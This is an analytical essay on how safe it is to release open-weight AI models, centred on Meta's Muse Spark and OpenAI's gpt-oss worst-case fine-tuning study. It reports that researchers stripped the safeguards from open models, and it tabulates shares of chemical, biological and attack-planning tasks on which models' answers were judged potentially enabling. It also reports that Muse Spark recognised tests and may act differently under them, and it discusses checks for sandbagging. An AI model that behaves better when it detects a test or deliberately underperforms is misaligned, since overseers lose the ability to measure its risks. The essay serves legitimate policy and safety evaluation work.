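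There is good evidence that people can remove the safeguards from open models. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, reported that the AI safety group Alice and the Financial Times got Meta's Llama 3.3 to answer dangerous requests. Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removing safeguards used to take time and expertise but has recently become much easier, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WNYC.

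The argument applies to people who set out to misuse a model. Most businesses that build a chatbot on Llama have no reason to strip out its refusals, and ordinary red-teaming gives them useful information about the model. Refusals also sometimes fail even when no one has removed them. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity despite the guardrails. Intact safeguards therefore protect less than they may seem to, in closed models as well as open ones.

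"Without safeguards" can also mean either that a tester has removed a model's refusals, which reveals the capabilities it already has, or that an attacker has trained it further on a dangerous subject, which may give it new ones. A developer that tests only with refusals removed could underestimate what people will eventually do with the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI ran the second kind of test on gpt-oss, its own open-weights model, and published the results in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* examines how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve hacking exercises.

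The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both subjects. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

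Comparing the model with o3 tests whether it exceeds a fixed threshold, and comparing it with open models tests how much its release adds to what people can already download. A developer needs both comparisons because a model could be dangerous in itself but add little to what is already available.

The study has weaknesses as a standard of comparison. OpenAI tested its own product, set its own threshold and covered only two subjects. The "worst case" also reflects the retraining methods of its time, and published weights will still be available when better methods arrive. Even so, the study addresses an open developer's decision much more directly than a refusal rate does.

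Meta doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for any Llama or Muse model. Its uplift studies on Llama 3.1 had the advantage over OpenAI's study of measuring what real people achieved with the model's help. But Meta did not describe retraining the model for harmful uses before giving it to participants. Meta has since accepted the principle, promising in its April 2026 framework to train models in the dangerous subject before any open release.

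### April 2026: Meta keeps Muse Spark closed

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark* and published its preparedness report 20 days later. Its tests came close to what the critics want in one respect, because Meta used the "helpful-only" version of the model for the most dangerous chemical and biological tasks. This version still had some of its safety training and refused a noticeable share of requests, so the testers also had to get around those refusals.

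Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta had released a year earlier, scored 26.1%. Meta said Muse Spark performed well above the level of human experts on this and two related tests. It rated the model "high risk" because it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a similar assessment of a version that reasons for longer.

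Still, Meta designed the assessment for a closed model. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether well-resourced experts could use the model to develop novel biological weapons, saying that future deployments would trigger one. Both choices were reasonable for an assistant running on Meta's servers, but they would not be for a downloadable model, because people could retrain it and connect it to any scientific software.

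Apollo Research found that Muse Spark often recognised tests, which raises another doubt, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. In Meta's own tests, the model flagged a possible test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2% of samples from internal ones. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

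That is fairly reassuring about the biological results. Meta also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and did not find sufficient evidence of it. It acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could make such checks look credible, and that observing behaviour could not rule this out. Retraining a model to do as well as possible in a dangerous subject would probably provide some extra protection, because the results would depend less on whether the model was holding back.

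By the critics' standard, Meta was right to keep this model closed. But its report covers the assistant's launch and does not establish that Meta withheld the weights because of the biological results. Many developers were disappointed. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, wrote on a personal blog that competition, safety and regulation all pushed Meta towards caution, and noted that Meta had said it hoped to open later versions.

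### October 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark Open

Six months later Meta did open one, Muse Spark Open, a version of the Muse Spark 1.2 model it had released in August. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta wrote that the extra safety training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs "without system guardrails". In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who had co-written the 2023 critique of the Transparency Index, estimated that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of AI capability by only about one point.

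The extra training should help when people run the model without a filter, but it protects much less once someone retrains the model. The PyTorch team announced in the same post that TorchTitan, a free training tool, already supported fine-tuning Muse Spark, so the release had to be safe even after users changed the model.

It isn't clear how the model met the thresholds for open release, given Meta's April rating of an earlier model in the same family. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, its new framework may set different thresholds, or it may have counted trained refusals as lowering the risk, as it did for the assistant in April. The announcement is slight evidence for the last explanation, because Meta wrote there that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". If the model passed because of its refusals, the result holds only for copies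 that nobody has tampered with.

Meta did not mention tests of retrained versions in the announcement. The April framework would have required such tests, but Meta evaluated this model under a newer one. By early December, seven weeks after the release, Meta did not appear to have published the promised full evaluation report.

Meta had led readers to expect a report. In April it said it would provide additional reports if it released versions with different risks, and it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* for a closed successor. A delay in reporting matters more for an open model, because criticism of the report will come too late to change the copies people already have.

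The remaining protections depend on users' cooperation. Lambert quotes the model card, in which Meta recommends running the model inside a larger system with additional guardrails. The licence includes an acceptable use policy, but Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Meta has also promised more oversight by its independent board, which will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This partly answers the Safety Index reviewers, although reviewing releases is a weaker power than blocking them. Meta did not mention any board review in the October announcement.

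Meta still keeps some models closed. Days before Muse Spark Open, it released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without opening it. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons. Zuckerberg had already written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta seems to accept that some models are too capable to release openly, at least for now. Similarly, the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models excludes the most advanced ones, as Constantin points out.

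### How much a release adds

Meta's best defence of the October release is that it may have added little risk, meaning that people could do little more harm with the new model than with everything they could already get. If attackers can download a stronger model and strip its safeguards, they have little reason to switch to a weaker one.

The general capability scores support Meta here, because people could still have downloaded strong Chinese models if Meta had withheld Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks it above the Chinese model GLM 5.2 but below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which Chinese developers had released in August and July. Lambert says that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

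However, a model can trail another overall and still be ahead in a dangerous subject. Meta published some evidence on this in April, comparing the helpful-only Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that would otherwise hold attackers back. One of the three, Model A, was close to the best open model then available. The table shows the share of tasks on which Meta judged each model's answers potentially enabling.

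| Type of task | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological threats (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Planning and carrying out an attack (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Muse Spark was ahead of Model A by two chemical tasks and behind it by one biological task. With so few tasks, these gaps are too small to show which model is more capable. Model A also graded all the answers, including its own, and Meta reported that experts disagreed about how to design and score such tasks. The safest conclusion is that the two were about equally capable of helping an attacker.

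So publishing Muse Spark's weights in April might have added little risk, even though Meta rated the model high-risk without safeguards. The rating and the comparison measure different things, much like the two comparisons in OpenAI's study. But these figures describe the April model. Muse Spark Open needs its own comparison with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 in chemistry, biology and hacking, which would fit naturally in a full evaluation report.

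A deeper problem with the added-risk argument is that small increases in risk can add up when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies in turn release models, each a little more capable than the last. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even though the first model may be harmless and the fifth dangerous. Meta and Chinese developers can each point to the other's releases in this way. Developers can catch this gradual increase only by comparing models with a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level.

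A model's popularity also matters. Lambert observes that people adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. This makes little difference to the gravest risks, because a determined attacker will not care where a model comes from. It could matter more for casual misuse such as scams, where people tend to use whatever is popular and easy to find.

### Openness as a source of safety

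Supporters of open weights also argue that openness makes AI safer, partly because outsiders can inspect the models. Meta says open releases are "part of how safety work advances across the field", and the research described above supports this. FAR.AI could measure how Llama 3 behaves without safeguards only because Meta had published the weights.

Inspecting a released model helps improve the next model more than the released one. Publishing a finding that a released model gives dangerous help may alert attackers as well as developers. A company can get some of the benefit of inspection earlier by giving selected outsiders deep access before release, as Meta did with the closed Muse Spark.

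In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that "balance of power" is the foundation of safety. He called it "inherently problematic" to think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe, and wrote that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity had not led to safe outcomes in the past. According to Fortune, his publicity campaign for the return to open weights also emphasised competition with Chinese rivals.

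The concern about concentrated power is legitimate, and none of the tests discussed here measures that risk. A company that controls access to the best AI can raise prices, cut off customers or favour its allies, while people who hold the weights can keep using a model whatever its developer decides. Meta weakens this argument for open weights somewhat by keeping the weights of its strongest model to itself.

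Whether spreading power also prevents attacks depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them, so timing matters. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put open models less than a year behind closed ones. Security researchers told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that this gap may give companies that patch their systems with closed models an advantage over attackers with open ones. That is a reason to delay some open releases rather than forbid them. In biology, open release looks riskier, because one successful attacker could do great harm, and giving everyone else the same model would not quickly produce vaccines or treatments.

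Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the choice that Zuckerberg presents a false one, because governments could regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or make companies liable for harm, regardless of who holds the weights. Fortune (2026) quoted a broader objection from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Aguirre objects to building such systems at all, so his criticism would apply equally if Meta kept every model closed. Daly's point bears more directly on open weights, because a country could allow their release and still require an independent test of what each model can do after hostile retraining.
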